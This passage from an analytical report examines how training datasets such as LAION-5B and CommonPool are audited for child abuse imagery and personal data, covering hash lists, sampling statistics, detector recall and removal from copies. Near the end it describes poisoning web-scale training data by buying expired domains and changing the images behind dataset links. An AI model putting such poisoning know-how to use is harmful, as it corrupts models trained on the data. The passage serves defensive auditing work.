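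Thiel told Hendrix that exact matching was "not the most desirable way to do it", since any change to a file prevents a match, but it was useful because the hashes already existed. Perceptual matching usually requires fetching the images. It also produces some false matches, so Thiel's team had experts check the results before using them to search for similar images. A false match would have led that search to other unrelated pictures.

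Whoever runs the comparison should publish the name and date of each hash list, the type of hash, and the share of rows covered. Results for individual images should go only to organisations authorised to receive them. If the comparison finds matches, holders of derived or related datasets also need to know that there is a problem, preferably before the press reports it.

Large companies already do this kind of screening before training. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items in its AI training data to NCMEC and removed them before training its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). All of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 came from hash matches to known images of real victims, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, although many people had taken the surge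 in AI-related reports as a sign of AI-generated abuse images.

In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, an Amazon spokesperson said that about 99.97% of the company's reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Amazon's count is over a hundred times LAION's, but the two are not comparable because Amazon deliberately used a loose matching rule and believes it reported too many items. Amazon has not disclosed where the data came from. If some came from a public dataset, its other users cannot learn this from Amazon's reports. Child-safety officials told Bloomberg that the missing information could also make it harder to find perpetrators and protect victims.

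### How possession laws limit independent audits

404 Media reported in 2023 that viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, even by accident. Most American institutions therefore can't check suspected images themselves. Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist, told the outlet that he relied on colleagues in Canada, where the law has exceptions for research. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status from local authorities and do this work in a secure police facility. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service that allows it to download, view and keep the images.

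In 2023 it was unclear how American courts would treat a table of links to illegal images, and Thiel told Hendrix that possession laws were not written for someone with about a thousand such images among billions on their hard drives. 404 Media later wrote that people who had downloaded the NudeNet collection could not have known what was in it without searching, but that having the files would technically be a crime. This gives researchers a reason not to scan their copies, because a laboratory that finds illegal files can no longer say it was unaware of them.

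These restrictions also make published findings difficult to verify. The links are withheld because they would help people find the images, so outsiders can't repeat Thiel's search or LAION's comparison. LAION notes that no third party has verified the figure of 1,008 since Stanford published it. LAION can't say how many of its own 2,236 matches were illegal, because it did not open the links. Readers have to rely mostly on the Canadian centre's judgement, so agreement between reports that depend on it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent audits.

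Britain has begun to change its rules for testing AI. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments for Lords* that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" when they tested whether their models could produce CSAM. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets the government create a defence for people it authorises to carry out such tests. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), further regulations must set out the defence, and the government can attach conditions to each authorisation or withdraw it.

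This defence is meant for testing whether a technology can create illegal material or was adapted to do so. Opening suspected images in a training dataset is a different activity, and the memorandum does not mention dataset audits. Unless the regulations are broader than the memorandum suggests, an auditor would still have to leave the viewing to an authorised organisation. The change may produce more evidence about models than about their training datasets, although a model's ability to generate such images does not show that its training data contained any.

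The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. A few illegal images in a general image dataset do not make it a tool made for generating abuse images, but the older laws against possessing those images still apply.

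*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules in November requiring large platforms to look beyond hash lists and detect previously unseen abuse images. The rules cover only content that users share publicly, and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They do not require dataset builders to scan their collections. They could reduce the number of abuse images that future web crawls pick up, but would not remove images from already downloaded copies of LAION-5B or CommonPool.

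## Auditing a related dataset for personal information

Child-protection organisations keep hash lists of CSAM, but nobody keeps such a list for private pictures. An auditor has to search for kinds of content, such as passports or medical scans, and estimate how much of each a dataset contains. The audit of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues is a good example to follow, and most of its steps would work on any dataset released as a table of links.

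### The CommonPool audit

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small version of CommonPool with its default settings. Its 12.8 million rows are a random 0.1% of the full dataset, so each item found there represents about 1,000 in the whole.

Much of the personal information in web images is text inside the picture. To search this text, the team used optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. They tested four OCR programs on 100 CommonPool images that they had transcribed by hand. The best, PaddleOCR, found 68% of the words, and the worst found 8%. An audit that uses a poor OCR program can therefore miss most of the text in a dataset's images.

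The team then searched the captions and the extracted text with Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects names, card numbers and similar details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers, so the team used its flags, along with keyword searches, only to decide which images to look at. They counted a document only after someone had checked it. Their counts are minimums because they leave out whatever the software failed to flag, including much of the non-English text.

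The checked images included credit cards with full numbers and security codes, driver's licences, passports, US Social Security numbers and birth certificates, though most of the birth certificates were celebrities'. The audit gives no total for identity documents, but MIT Technology Review's *AI training data set contains millions of personal records, researchers find* (2025) refers to "millions of images" of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other documents. That would require thousands of them in the small version, which the audit does not report. The audit is good evidence that CommonPool contains these documents, but not of how many.

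Besides pictures and captions, personal information appears in Exif tags, which are details that cameras embed in image files. CommonPool's download program extracts and stores these tags. About 102,000 images in the small version had a location tag. The team examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which scales to about 29 million images in the full dataset. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had someone's full name in the tags.

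### How the team reached its estimates

For the résumé estimate, the team searched the OCR text for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 rows, of which 3,634 still had an image. They discarded illegible documents and obvious fakes, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a profile or news article shared at least three details with the résumé, such as job title, city and graduation year. They confirmed 168 matches.

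Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 résumés in the full dataset. The published 95% interval is 136,000 to 200,000, and its lower end is the source of the phrase "at least 136,000". For a rare item, the standard error of a count is roughly the square root of the count, so an ordinary 95% interval would be about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval so that several estimates are likely to be right at the same time. Their figures fit a correction for three estimates:

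(168 ± 2.39 × √168) × 1,000 ≈ 137,000 to 199,000.

The interval covers only résumés that the team could match to someone online. The other 637 documents may include many résumés of real people whose online profiles are private or don't exist, as well as samples with invented names. If all 805 were genuine, the full dataset would contain about 805,000 résumés.

Some of the 168 résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Nearly two-thirds came from Bing or Pinterest image servers, and 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site. A person who deletes a résumé from their own page may therefore leave copies elsewhere that later datasets can include.

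For faces, the team compared two detectors on 100,000 random images. CommonPool's builders had used one called SCRFD to mark the faces that the download program blurs. It found at least one face in about 25,000 of the images. Amazon's Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The team looked at all of these and confirmed human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes. The estimate for the full dataset is therefore

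12.8 billion × 854 / 100,000 ≈ 109 million

images, with a corrected interval of 100 to 119 million. The blurring tool missed about three images for every hundred in which it found a face, so it worked on most of them. Most of the missed faces were also tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels, and would be hard to recognise. On the other hand, the count leaves out about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more, and any faces that both detectors missed.

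The tool did worse on a group of images where a missed face matters more. The team had found 142 rows that gave a person's full name along with their religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed faces, and 119 had the annotations that trigger blurring. The other 20, or 14%, would appear unblurred beside the person's name. These rows were not a random sample, so the 14% cannot be generalized to CommonPool as a whole. The captions of the 119 blurred images still identify the person.

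### Pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M

Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched all of LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds. They chose these images because they often show a name, hospital and date, and because parents like to share them online.

The team first tried comparing CLIP embeddings with those of 22 example images or 100 phrases. In tests, these methods were right only 77% and 83% of the time, partly because CLIP gives ultrasounds and pictures of babies similar embeddings. The team then trained classifiers on 9,900 images, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds. The best classifier was right 97% of the time. It used existing embeddings for LAION-400M, so the team could search all the images without downloading them.

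The classifier flagged 1,364 images. Removing duplicates left 1,045, and a manual check left 833. The test results are a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on LAION-400M. In the test, it wrongly flagged 1.4% of the other images, a rate that would produce over 5 million false alarms among 400 million images. The actual number was far lower, probably because the test deliberately included difficult cases such as other kinds of ultrasound. The 4% miss rate for ultrasounds in the test may not hold for LAION-400M either.

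To look for missed ultrasounds, Lohanimit and colleagues took a million images from LAION-400M and examined the 1,872 that the classifier had come closest to flagging. None was a pregnancy ultrasound. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifier found only about 2.6 genuine ones per million images, counting duplicates. Even if it had missed as many as it found, a sample of a million images would have about a 7% chance of containing no missed ones. The true number could therefore be about twice the number found.

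The 833 images vary greatly in how private they are. They include stock photographs and pictures of ultrasound machines as well as family announcements. Software detected a name, location, date or phone number in 191 of them, and all four in 18. The team checked this software by hand on 200 images. For names, it had a precision of 62% and a recall of 35%, so its 228 detected names imply about 400 real ones:

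228 × 0.62 / 0.35 ≈ 404.

The same correction lowers the number of locations from 120 to about 90. Some names may also be invented, since 67 of the pictures are baby shower invitations, which shops sell with sample text. Hong and colleagues checked whether the people named in résumés were real, but Lohanimit and colleagues do not report a similar check.

A similar classifier could search CommonPool's CLIP embeddings for ultrasounds. Another team would probably have to train its own, because Lohanimit and colleagues planned to delete their training images and models to protect the people in them.

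### Children's photographs

Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children, from every state and territory. One shows two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, with a caption that gives their full names and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch could not find information about them anywhere else on the internet.

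LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them, and Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in September that LAION had removed some. The confirmation makes the finding unusually strong evidence that these pictures were in the dataset, but the finding is weak evidence of how common such pictures are. Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of LAION-5B's images, or fewer than 5,850, and does not describe how it selected them. The 170 photographs it found can't be scaled up to an estimate of at least 170 million pictures of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, because that would require a random sample and the researchers were looking for such children. They are probably right that their count is a large underestimate, since they looked at so little of the dataset.

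Children's pictures are hard to find with keywords. *Large image datasets* found children in 30 of ImageNet's categories, including "screwdriver" and "computer keyboard". Choosing websites meant for children doesn't work well either. In CommonPool's small version, Hong and colleagues found about 13,000 images from sites that Cloudflare considers safe for children, but these mainly showed toys and cartoons. Another 315 came from sites in programmes for complying with US rules on children's online privacy, and only 14 of these showed a child's face. The team estimates that the full dataset has 272,000 to 358,000 images from sites in these programmes, but doesn't estimate from this how many children are in the dataset.

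The random sample used for the face estimate is more informative. Of its 854 images with missed faces, 48 clearly showed a child under 13. That scales to about 6 million images in CommonPool, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 8.1 million. This estimate covers only images where the tool failed to mark any face, so the total number of images showing children must be much higher.

Lohanimit and colleagues warn that people can misuse children's images in datasets to create synthetic exploitation material, a risk beyond exposure of the original picture. They cite *Neglected Risks*, a 2025 paper by Caetano and colleagues on such images. Human Rights Watch reports that people have already used models trained on LAION data to make explicit images from innocent photographs of children.

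### Signs that owners objected

Lee and colleagues looked for signs that the owners of CommonPool's pictures, or the websites hosting them, had restricted their use.

| Sign | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | About 122 million English pairs | Automatic search of captions, text in images and Exif tags in a 1% sample |
| Watermark | 9–13% of images | 106 of 955 random images, checked by hand |
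| Terms of service that forbid scraping | 60% of English pairs from the 50 largest domains | Two people read each site's terms |

About 89% of the copyright notices come from Exif tags. The search counted any entry in the copyright field, even just a photographer's name. Such an entry is a claim of ownership but does not show that the owner refused permission to train on the picture. Notices in captions or visible in the images account for at most about 14 million pairs.

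The 60% figure covers only pairs from the 50 largest domains, which supply about 45% of the English pairs. About 27% of all English pairs are therefore known to come from domains that forbid scraping. The study did not check the terms of the other domains. Nearly half the pairs from the largest domains were on content delivery networks or web-hosting services, whose terms may differ from those of the site that published the picture.

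Websites can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Of the pairs from sites that mention Common Crawl's crawler in this file, 89% came from sites that now block it completely. Common Crawl obeys these files, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the sites added the restriction after the crawl. The program for downloading CommonPool does not check robots.txt, so people who download the dataset today still request pictures from these sites.

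Findings about domains are easy to apply to other datasets, because an auditor can count how many links in LAION-5B or COYO-700M lead to the same domains. But permission from a website or photographer is different from permission from the person in the picture. For example, a parent may have hired the photographer without asking the child.

### When the law exempts public data

The researcher Jesse Dodge told Scientific American that crawlers can easily reach almost anything that isn't behind a login page. Dataset builders can argue that their material was already public, but it can include things that the uploader did not expect strangers to find. One of the Australian photographs came from an unlisted YouTube video, which anyone with the link can watch but which does not appear in YouTube's search results.

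The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, with no general exemption for public information. Anyone who uses such information needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. Sensitive details such as health or religion have stricter rules, with an exception for details that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception doesn't apply to details someone else posted.

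California and Oregon laws define personal data differently. Both exclude "publicly available" information, so whether they protect a piece of information depends on how it became public. The exemption includes government records, widely distributed media, and information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. California's exemption does not cover information that someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge.

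All three laws would therefore cover a leaked passport scan. The GDPR would also cover a résumé that its owner had posted publicly and a newspaper photograph of a named person, while the California and Oregon laws might exempt both.

Hong and colleagues argue that a dataset like CommonPool cannot qualify for the exemption as a whole, because an automatic scraper cannot judge what each person intended. About 0.4% of its pairs, or some 50 million, link to a site that now requires a login, and the table doesn't show whether the site required one when it was crawled. Their argument against treating everything in CommonPool as public is strong, but they cite no court decision that applies it to such a dataset. They also urge states to explicitly exclude scraped data from the exemption, which suggests that the current wording leaves room for disagreement.

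Their claim about children in Oregon is less secure. They write that Oregon requires consent for using any child's data, even from a public website, because the law classes it as sensitive. But they also say that the law doesn't count public information as personal data, in which case the rule for sensitive data might never apply to it. The GDPR is clearer. Its preamble says that children "merit specific protection", but the regulation doesn't make children's data one of its special categories. One passage of the audit incorrectly lists it as one.

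The duties also depend on who holds the data, so the same photograph in two related datasets can create different obligations for their holders. LAION is a German nonprofit, so the GDPR applies to it directly. Hong and colleagues think California's and Oregon's laws probably didn't cover the academics who built CommonPool, but those laws may cover a large company that trains a model on the dataset.

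### Whether LAION-5B has the same personal information

Coverage of the CommonPool audit suggested that LAION-5B probably contained the same personal information, because the two datasets share a source. This could mean that LAION-5B has the same kinds of content, similar rates of each kind, or the same individual images.

There is good evidence that LAION-5B contains the same kinds of content. Human Rights Watch found named children in it, and Hong and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which an artist found photographs from their own medical records there. The ultrasound study found names and dates in LAION-400M, which has a similar history. The evidence for passports, credit cards and résumés is indirect but still strong, because LAION-5B drew on the same archive as the audited dataset, and neither LAION's CLIP threshold nor its NSFW classifier was meant to remove documents.

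There is much less evidence that the rates are similar. Watermarks are the only feature here that the same team checked by hand in both datasets. Lee and colleagues found them on 11.1% of the CommonPool images and 13.5% of the LAION-5B images they checked, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But watermarks are common on stock photographs, and their frequency is weak evidence of how often résumés or passports appear.

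If LAION-5B contained résumés at the same rate as CommonPool, about 77,000 of them would match a person online. The true number could be much higher or lower, because LAION kept only pairs with high CLIP scores. A résumé with an accurate caption, such as "nurse's résumé", might pass this filter, but one captioned with a file name might not. Hong and colleagues could test this by checking how many of their 168 résumés score above LAION's threshold, since CommonPool includes the scores.

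The estimate of 100 million missed faces doesn't apply to LAION-5B, because it measures the failures of CommonPool's blurring tool. Hong and colleagues list no face blurring among LAION-5B's privacy measures. If a quarter of its images had faces, as SCRFD's results suggest for CommonPool, a user could download about 1.5 billion images with unblurred faces.

Some individual images are almost certainly in both datasets, but any particular one probably isn't. By the earlier rough estimate, about 14% of CommonPool's pairs are also in LAION-5B. If résumés are typical, about 24 of the 168 would be there, or about 12 at the lower estimate of 7%. Copies at other addresses could raise these numbers. For example, the team traced a document with a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had taken its copy from a different site.

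Outsiders can't check this from the published audit because Hong and colleagues paraphrased captions, replaced personal details and made sure that searching for the altered text would not lead to the originals, to protect the people concerned. But the researchers could search LAION-5B's table for the 168 links themselves and publish only the number of matches. This would not identify anyone, though it would miss copies at other addresses.

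## Judging what a clean audit result rules out

Most of the audits described so far found problems, but someone deciding whether to use a dataset is more likely to read that an audit found none. Such a result can be weak evidence even about the audited dataset, because the auditor checked too few items, the tools missed some problems, or the files have changed since. It is even weaker evidence about a related dataset, which contains items the auditor never had. We can roughly quantify each of these gaps.

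### When a sample contains nothing

Suppose a share p of a dataset's items are harmful, and an auditor draws n items at random and recognises every harmful one. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is very close to

p = 3 / n.

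Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when the count is zero. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The small version of CommonPool is a random sample of 12.8 million items from 12.8 billion. If an auditor checked all of them for some kind of image and found none, the upper limit for the full dataset would be

12.8 billion × 3 / 12.8 million = 3,000

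images. Few auditors could check a sample that large, and even then a few thousand harmful images could remain.

Smaller samples can easily miss a known problem. LAION's 2,236 matches with hash lists amount to about one row in 2.6 million. A random sample of one million rows from LAION-5B would contain 0.38 of these matches on average, and none about 68% of the time. An auditor would need to sample about 7.8 million rows for a 95% chance of including at least one.

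The limit is an upper bound on the number of harmful items, not an estimate of it. An auditor who checks 1,000 CommonPool images and finds nothing harmful gets a limit of 38 million for the full dataset. The limit is that high because the sample was small, and it is no reason to think the dataset contains anywhere near 38 million harmful images. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these effects look more common than they are.

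A limit for the whole dataset can also hide a problem in one part of it. If 1% of the rows have captions in a particular language, the sample of 12.8 million includes only about 128,000 of them. The limit for that language is then one in 43,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall limit of one in 4.3 million. All 3,000 images that could remain might have captions in that language.

The rule also requires a random sample of items. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 websites at random and checks 1,000 images from each. If harmful images are concentrated on a few sites, the million images may be little more informative than 1,000 independent draws.

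### Choosing a sample size in advance

Vets face a similar problem when a country claims that its cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", a low infection rate that their testing should be able to detect, and calculate the chance of detecting it. A dataset auditor can do the same by stating before the audit what rate of harmful images the sample should reveal.

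Vets also calculate how likely it is that a herd is free of infection after every test comes back negative. The answer depends on how likely infection was beforehand, which matters for a dataset with a contaminated relative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a dataset contains illegal images at LAION-5B's rate and a 20% chance that it contains none. A clean sample of one million items, checked with a perfect detector, lowers the 80% to

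0.8 × 0.68 / (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2) = 73%.

A clean sample of 12.8 million would lower it to about 3%. The 80% is invented, and a real dataset could have a rate somewhere in between. But the example shows why a known problem in a related dataset is a good reason to ask for a larger sample.

Testing the images most likely to be matches is more efficient than testing at random, just as it is more efficient to test the animals most likely to be infected. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of its matches scored above 0.99 on its NSFW classifier, and that the lowest scored 0.95. About 176 million rows in LAION-5B scored above 0.45. If all 2,236 matches are among these rows, a random sample of about 236,000 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one match. A random sample from the whole dataset would need about 7.8 million rows to have the same chance.

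But a clean result would then cover only the high-scoring rows, and some of the suspected images in LAION-5B scored lower. The method is also less useful for CommonPool, because its builders had already removed the images that their version of the classifier scored highly.

### When the detector misses items

When researchers report that a treatment had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how many patients they studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked.

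For a dataset audit, thoroughness means recall. If a detector finds a share r of the harmful items it examines, an item appears in the count only if it is in the sample and the detector catches it. The limit becomes

p = 3 / (n × r).

For the sample of 12.8 million CommonPool images, a recall of 90% raises the limit for the full dataset from 3,000 to about 3,300. A recall of 60% raises it to 5,000, and a recall of 10% to 30,000.

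The auditor therefore needs a realistic value of r, which can be hard to get. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automated ways of finding images of children, to see whether developers could remove all such images before training an image generator. The best method combined a model that examined the picture and caption with a long list of words for children. It found 93.9% of the images of children in a sample from CC3M, a web dataset with carefully cleaned captions, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children.

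The same method found only 87.3% of the images of children in a sample from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION-400M with about 50 million links to pictures of faces. Creţu and colleagues estimate that it missed about 519,000 images of children among the 34.3 million images they had downloaded. With the recall from CC3M, their estimate would have been about 249,000. The higher figure is uncertain because the LAION-Face sample contained only 237 images of children, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%.

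Other tests of the same task gave different results. Creţu and colleagues cite a recall of at most 75.3% in a test of two commercial systems, and 99.0% in a study by Caetano and colleagues. The second study used only images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", which may have made the task easier. A developer who quotes a high recall should therefore say which images it was measured on.

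### What a hash list can't find

The formula with r works best when a detector's misses are more or less random. Suppose an auditor scans an entire dataset with a detector that has an independent 60% chance of catching each harmful image. If the dataset contained four harmful images, the detector would have a 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, chance of missing all of them. A clean result would therefore be good evidence that there were at most three.

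A hash list finds every listed file if the file is unchanged, but it can't find an image that nobody has listed. A clean result from a full scan therefore rules out exact copies of the listed files, but it sets no limit on how many altered copies or unlisted images remain. Thiel needed other methods to find the unlisted images in LAION-5B.

Relying on a single list can also be misleading. LAION's first list, 1.5 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation, matched only one of the roughly 2.3 billion rows with non-English captions, while later lists found hundreds in the same rows. Even with the foundation's longer list, an auditor who checked a random sample of 12.8 million rows from LAION-5B would have found nothing about 96% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with all the lists that LAION eventually used.

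A clean result also depends on the date of the list used. LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM", based on lists from July 2024. Images that child-protection organisations have identified since then could still be in the dataset, so anyone relying on this claim today should ask for a comparison with newer lists. LAION also concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough to guarantee protection, which is a reason to use hash lists and classifiers together.

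A report of "no confirmed cases" also doesn't rule out harmful material. Auditors usually check flagged items before counting them, which removes false alarms. But as in Thiel's study, items that experts can't confirm may still be harmful. Auditors should therefore report how many flagged items remain unresolved.

### When the audit covered a related dataset

Suppose auditors have examined dataset A, and the holder of a related dataset B removes everything they flagged. Let c be the share of B's problem items that are also in A, and let r be the audit's recall. The audit flagged a share r of the shared items, so the holder can remove a share c × r of B's problem items. The share that remains is

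1 − c × r.

If c is 40% and r is 60%, the holder removes 24% of B's problem items and 76% remain. The next table gives the remaining share for other values.

| Share of B's problem items also in A | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% | Recall 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| 40% | 88% | 76% | 64% | 60% |
| 80% | 76% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 100% | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

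The last row applies to a derived dataset that takes everything from A. In the other rows, even a perfect audit of A leaves all the problem items that were never in A. By the earlier rough estimate, about 14% of CommonPool's pairs are also in LAION-5B. If the same share of its problem items is in LAION-5B, removing everything flagged by a perfect audit of LAION-5B would leave 86% of CommonPool's problem items in place. An audit with 60% recall would leave 92%.

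The formula requires c to be the containment of problem items, which can be very different from the containment of all items if one dataset has stricter filters.

The r used must be the audit's recall for the shared items, which could be higher than its recall for A as a whole. Widely copied images are more likely than others to be in both datasets, and probably also more likely to be on a hash list. If recall were 90% for the shared items in the example, 64% of B's problem items would remain instead of 76%.

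The formula also assumes that the holder of B can recognise every flagged item. If comparing links finds only 80% of them, for instance, the holder removes 40% × 60% × 80%, or about 19%, leaving about 81%.

Finally, the auditors need to have examined all of A. Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, which is enough to estimate how much personal information it contains. But if someone used their findings as a removal list for a related dataset, with c at 40% and r at 60%, about 99.98% of that dataset's problem items would remain.

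Auditing B directly is usually much better than relying on the audit of A. Suppose B has 1,000 problem items. After the holder removes the 240 that the audit of A flagged, 760 remain, of which 600 were never in A and 160 were in A but went undetected. Running the same detector on B would find about 360 of the 600 and probably none of the 160, since it already missed them in A. That leaves 400, the same number that would remain if the holder had only run the detector on B. The findings from A are most useful when the holder can't run the same audit, as is often true of CSAM, or when the audit of A used a better detector.

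If the audit of A found nothing, it gives the holder of B no items to remove. The result is evidence only that few of the items the two datasets share are harmful. It doesn't limit how many of B's other items could be harmful.

### When links die

An audit of a URL table covers only the files that the auditors could download on a particular date. When Hong and colleagues downloaded the small version of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the links, or about 2.7 million, failed. All of them had worked when the builders assembled the dataset about two years earlier. At that rate, the auditors would have been unable to download about 2.7 billion images in the full dataset, though people who downloaded it earlier may still have them. The older LAION-Face had lost even more; Creţu and colleagues could download only 69% of it in autumn 2024.

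An image that fails to download may still be online. About 35% of the failures in the CommonPool audit were broken or dead links, but in another 19% the website refused permission. When the team opened some of the refused links by hand, the images appeared normally. The websites had probably detected and blocked the download program, so someone using different software might still get the images.

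Links whose captions mentioned résumés failed much less often than average, while those that mentioned invoices, credit cards or Social Security numbers failed slightly more often. A 2025 audit could therefore somewhat underestimate how many financial documents a copy from 2023 contains, even after correcting for the overall failure rate.

Dead links and imperfect recall combine to weaken a clean result. If 78.6% of the 12.8 million sampled images are available and the detector finds 60% of the harmful ones, the sample is equivalent to about 6 million perfectly checked images. The limit for the full dataset then rises from 3,000 to about 6,400, and that figure assumes the missing images are like the others.

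### When links lead to different files

Links that still work may lead to new pictures, and someone other than the website's original owner may have changed them. If an owner lets a domain name expire, someone else can register it and decide what the old links return. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) warn in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a malicious new owner could use this to put harmful images into later downloads. An audit of the original files could not reveal such a change.

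In 2022, researchers found that expired domains had hosted 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en, 0.71% in LAION-400M and 1.51% in COYO-700M (about 11 million images). Some of COYO-700M's domains had expired before the dataset was released, because its builders had spent nearly a year collecting it.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited this. They compared LAION-400M's original CLIP embeddings with those of images they downloaded later. By August 2022, about 183 million images, more than two-fifths of the dataset, had changed at least slightly. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that appeared malicious.

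This clean result also comes from a sample, so the rule of three can help gauge its strength. If the check had covered 3,000 domains chosen at random, up to one in 1,000 could still have been malicious, or about 4,200 of the 4.2 million domains with a changed image. The check is good evidence that malicious replacement was not widespread in 2022, but it can't show that nobody had done it. It also doesn't cover later changes, and people kept downloading the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimated that LAION-400M had at least ten full downloads a month, each of which could produce a slightly different collection.

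As a defence, they recommend publishing an exact hash of every file. The download program then computes the hash of each file it receives and discards any that don't match. They added this check to img2dataset as an option, so it only protects users who turn it on. Hashes are now available for LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B, among others. If auditors examine the same files that the hashes describe, their result also applies to later downloads that pass the check. LAION makes this argument for Re-LAION-5B, whose hashes date from early 2023.

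An exact hash check also rejects images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for CC3M from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who required a match would have kept a third of the dataset and lost 1.8 million working images, many of which had probably only been resized or recompressed.

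Perceptual hashes, such as those in COYO-700M, would keep more of these images. But they are a poor defence against an attacker, who can alter a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matches the original image's. A reasonable compromise is to accept files whose exact hashes match and treat all others as unaudited images that need screening.

### What common claims support

Dataset builders and model developers rarely give all the details needed for these calculations. The table lists claims they often make, what each one supports, and what to ask next.

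| Claim | What it supports | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "The parent was cleaned" | The new version of the parent lacks the items its builders removed | Which version did this dataset start from, and what other sources did it use? |
| "We ran an NSFW filter" | The dataset has fewer images of the kinds the filter recognises | What was the filter's recall on this dataset, and at what threshold? |
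| "A sample showed nothing" | The rate is probably below 3 / (n × r), if the sample was random | How many items did you check, how did you choose them, and what share of known cases does your method find? |
| "We found no matches with a hash list" | The scanned files include no exact copies of the listed files, if the hashes are exact | Whose list was it, from what date, and how many rows had a usable hash? |
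| "An audit of a similar dataset found nothing" | Few of the items that the two datasets share are harmful | What share of this dataset's items did the audit cover? |
| "We audited the dataset last year" | The result applies to the files that the auditors downloaded then | How many links failed, and did you publish hashes of the files you checked? |

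## Removing material from copies, derived datasets and models

When an auditor finds an item in one dataset, deleting it there usually leaves it elsewhere. Suppose a preschool puts a photograph of a child on its website, with the child's name as alt text. Common Crawl archives the page, and a team extracts the link for a URL table. Other people download the picture, merge the table into new datasets and train models on the result. The child's parents then ask everyone involved to delete the photograph.

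| Place | Who can act | What can stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The preschool or its hosting company | Copies on other sites, and everything people have already downloaded |
| Crawl archive | Common Crawl | The link and alt text, in archive files it has already published |
| URL table | The dataset's builders | Older versions of the table, and rows that link to other copies |
| Downloaded images | Whoever downloaded them | Backups, and every other person's download |
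| Derived dataset | Its builders | Older versions, new captions and embeddings |
| Trained model | Its developer | Anything the model memorised, and copies of the model that users have downloaded |

The best place to start is the website, because once the preschool deletes the picture, nobody can download it through that link again. But hosts can be slow to remove even illegal material. LAION called it worrying that about 1,000 links to already known abuse images still worked more than a year after it had assembled LAION-5B. A site owner who wants to keep a lawful photograph may leave it up indefinitely.

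### Whether Common Crawl deletes anything

Common Crawl's copy of a page includes the image tag, so the link and alt text stay in the archive even if every dataset builder deletes the row for that image. New datasets can draw on old snapshots, as CommonPool did with snapshots going back to 2014. If the image is still online, the next team to process the same snapshot could collect it again.

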